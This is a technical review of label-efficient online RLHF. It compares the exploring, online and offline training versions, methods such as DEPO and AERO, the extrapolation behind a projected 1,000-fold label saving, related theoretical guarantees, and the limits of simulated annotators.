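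Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version avoided the collapse, but the results were worse. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge works. A plausible reason is that suppressing a response moves probability to other text, which may be worse. Without the nudge, every pair suppresses one response as strongly as it reinforces the other. The nudge makes the reinforcement stronger than the suppression, which favours responses that the policy already writes.

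### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

The experiment used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and another 1,000 for the final evaluation. The simulated annotator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and sampled a choice from it. The final evaluation used the same simulator to compare the trained policy with the starting one.

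Asghari and colleagues compared four versions:

| Version | Source of responses | Updates | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Once, after all the labels | Random |
| Periodic | Latest retrained policy | Retrained from the start every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Random |
| Exploring | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Most disagreement |

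The exploring version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate the offline version reached with 200,000, a break-even ratio below 0.1. At the prices Skywork's team estimated, using 180,000 fewer labels would save $18,000 to $126,000.

The saving in labels doesn't seem to require generating more text. The offline version samples about four responses per label, two for the annotator and two for policy training, or 800,000 in total. The exploring version samples 32 per label but uses a tenth as many labels, so it samples 640,000 in total.

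Collecting labels while the policy learns requires annotators who respond quickly. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and training pauses for each one. The rounds take a little over two days of continuous work at ten minutes each, but most of a year at one day each. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls feedback at every round impractical and proposes "lazy" updates that need people less often.

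### Fresh responses or better pairs?

The tenfold saving comes from combining fresh responses, continual updating and the choice of pairs. The online version, which has the first two but not the third, did better than the offline version and worse than the exploring one. So choosing the pairs helps, and so does the combination of fresh responses and continual updating. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, likewise concludes that periodic and plain online training "help but do not close the gap". But Asghari and colleagues show their results only as curves and don't give the number of labels the online version needed, so their text doesn't show how much of the saving comes from each part.

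The periodic version first refreshes its policy after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it is still identical to the offline version and adds little information about the headline result. A team that retrained every few thousand labels might get part of the saving in labels without the 313 rounds.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of pair selection by keeping the policy fixed. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, an exploration rule selected two, and a simulated annotator built on Gemini Pro chose between them. For evaluation, the learned reward model picked the best of 100 responses. The best exploration rule, Double Thompson Sampling with ten reward heads, needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000.

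Choosing pairs alone seems able to account for a tenfold saving, but a weak baseline may have inflated that figure. Every method trained on only its latest 3,200 labels at any time, and all the curves levelled off. When the baseline's curve is nearly flat, the baseline needs many more labels to match even a small improvement.

The 2024 experiments also tested the variance rule that the 2026 system uses. The rule did very well at first but then fell far behind Double Thompson Sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to labels being used on responses that didn't help find the best one. This may matter less when the policy is learning, because the policy gradually stops writing poor responses. Asghari and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two rules in that setting.

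Other experiments suggest a smaller benefit from exploration. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B Llama policy with DPO in three rounds, collecting new labels in each. Their method, DEPO, adds a bonus for responses that differ from past comparisons in directions those comparisons cover poorly. The bonus uses the same kind of uncertainty as the D-optimal rule. The table shows win rates on prompts like those used in training.

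| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 62.4% | 66.6% | 72.5% |
| DEPO | 62.6% | 68.9% | 74.1% |

Without the bonus, two more rounds raised the win rate by 10.1 points, and the bonus added another 1.6 points. Those rounds also added labels, so fresh responses don't account for all of the 10.1 points. If the rounds are equal in size, online DPO would need about 2.4 rounds to match DEPO's win rate after its second round, a break-even ratio of roughly 0.84.

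### Choosing which prompts need a label

The DeepMind loop labels one pair for every prompt it queries, even if the reward heads agree about all 16 responses. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, November 2026) saves labels by not sending such prompts to the annotator. Each reward head votes for the response it scores highest out of 20. If the votes are widely split, the annotator labels a pair. Otherwise the reward model labels the pair it is most confident about. That label trains only the policy, because training the reward model on it would reinforce the reward model's own mistakes.

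The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of annotator labels in brackets. SEA is an earlier method that also explores with an ensemble.

| Policy | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

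AERO matched or beat SEA with 60% to 70% of the labels. The 8B results come from a single run, and the difference between SEA and AERO on the 1B policy is well within the error. AlpacaEval's judge is independent of the simulated annotator used in training, so these results are more convincing than a win rate from that same annotator.

A control experiment on the 1B policy sent the same proportion of prompts to the annotator as AERO did, but chose them at random. AERO had a higher average win rate than the control at every label budget, so the saving doesn't come only from replacing some of the annotator's labels with the reward model's.

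### The projected 1,000-fold gain

Asghari and colleagues expect the exploring version's advantage to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to about 1,000-fold at a million. They fitted this curve to the win rates of the exploring and offline versions:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate would be 50%, and b sets how quickly the rate approaches 100%. Each version has its own a and b. To find the gain, let m be the number of offline labels that gives the same win rate as n exploring labels:

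(m/a_off)^(−b_off) = (n/a_exp)^(−b_exp)

Solving for m and dividing by n gives

gain = m/n = constant × n^(b_exp/b_off − 1)

Between 20,000 and a million labels, n grows 50-fold while the projected gain grows 100-fold. The ratio of the exponents must therefore satisfy

50^(b_exp/b_off − 1) = 100

which gives b_exp/b_off = 1 + log(100)/log(50) ≈ 2.2. The projection thus requires the exploring version's exponent to be about 2.2 times the offline one, and for this to remain true far beyond the data.

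The result is sensitive to that ratio. With the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 1.8 would give about a 230-fold gain at a million labels, and a ratio of 1.5 would give a 71-fold gain. If the exponents were equal, the gain would stay tenfold.

With 200,000 training prompts and one label for each, projecting the exploring curve to a million labels means extrapolating to at least five times the size of the data. Projecting the offline curve to a billion labels means extrapolating to 5,000 times that size. Nobody has tested whether offline training keeps improving that far. If it levels off first, there is no break-even point to project.

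The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. But on a prompt where the starting policy already gives the best possible answer, a better policy can only tie. If that is true of 10% of prompts, the win rate can't exceed 95%, and the real curves will eventually fall below the fitted ones. Unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured in a simulator, the 1,000-fold gain is a guess based on the shape of two curves.

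### What the theory guarantees

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* does not prove that its rule is efficient. Other researchers have studied guarantees for simpler versions of the problem, and several of their results concern which responses to compare.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a label carries little information when one response is much better than the other. Suppose an excellent response has a true reward of 9, a good one 8 and a poor one 0. Against the poor response, the excellent one wins 99.988% of the time and the good one 99.966%. Telling these rates apart at two standard errors takes about 80,000 labels. If the excellent and good responses are compared directly, about 15 labels are enough to show which is better, because the excellent one wins 73% of the time.

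If an algorithm keeps comparing new responses with those of a weak starting policy, the number of labels it needs can therefore grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Chen and colleagues instead draw the second response from a recent version of the policy, and periodically replace that version with a newer one. They also reward exploration according to the predicted chance of winning rather than the predicted reward. They prove that the number of labels needed then grows only polynomially with the reward range.

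Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that optimism can also choose the wrong comparisons. Optimistic methods favour responses whose rewards are uncertain and might be very high. Suppose response A has a reward of 1, while B and C have rewards of 0. If it is still uncertain how B and C compare with A, an optimistic method may produce B and C repeatedly. The annotator then compares them with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with A. For one such method, Li and Yan prove that the number of rounds this can last grows exponentially with the ratio of the reward range to the strength of the KL penalty. When that ratio is 10, the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying far from the best one for 11,000 rounds.

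Their solution is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy and to measure optimism relative to the current policy. The average loss per round then shrinks at close to the square-root rate when the KL penalty is weak. The proof covers a fixed set of responses without prompts, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model. DEPO also has a guarantee, but part of its bound still grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

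Exploration may not need a special rule. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that an online learner can rely on its current reward estimate alone, as long as it keeps the KL penalty. Its total loss then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The penalty stops the policy from ruling out any response that the starting model could produce, so some exploration happens automatically. In the paper's experiments, this approach did about as well as more elaborate ones.

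Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves the stronger result that the total loss from choosing the response the reward model ranks highest stays bounded however long training continues. The proof assumes that the true reward function is in the class the model can learn, and that the best response is ahead of all others by at least a fixed margin.

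These guarantees can include very large constants. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, Kang's bound allows a response to become about 485 million (e^20) times less likely than under the starting policy. A response that rare would never appear in practice. The theory is therefore compatible with the benefit Asghari and colleagues found, but it makes the plain online version an important baseline.

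### No human annotators yet

None of these experiments collected labels from people while the policy was learning. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model instead, and in a separate coding experiment they compared programs by running test cases. Singhal and colleagues used a reward model that always gives the same answer for the same input, and they list noisy or human feedback as future work.

The DeepMind simulator is more realistic because its choices are random and it is much larger than the policy. But its choices exactly follow the Bradley–Terry model, which the reward heads also assume, whereas human preferences can form cycles and differ between annotators. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator agreed with about 75% of human choices on held-out data, so its preferences could differ considerably from people's.

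Using the same simulator for labels and evaluation makes its mistakes harder to detect. If the simulator overrates confident answers, a policy that learns to sound confident will win more often, and a method that learns the simulator's preferences faster will also learn its mistakes faster. Human judges might prefer the offline policy at the point where the simulator rates the offline and online policies equally.

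Zhou and Biyik blamed their poor results with human labels on disagreement between people, which could also distort the choice of pairs here. The DeepMind rule should eventually stop querying pairs on which people are evenly split, because the heads can all learn to predict a probability of one half. But if different groups of annotators label different batches, the heads may keep changing their predictions.

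A direct test would be affordable. At Skywork's prices, 20,000 human labels each for the exploring version and the plain online version would cost $4,000 to $28,000 in total, plus the cost of having other people judge the final policies. It would be harder to keep enough annotators available to return 64 labels at a time, more than 300 times in a row.
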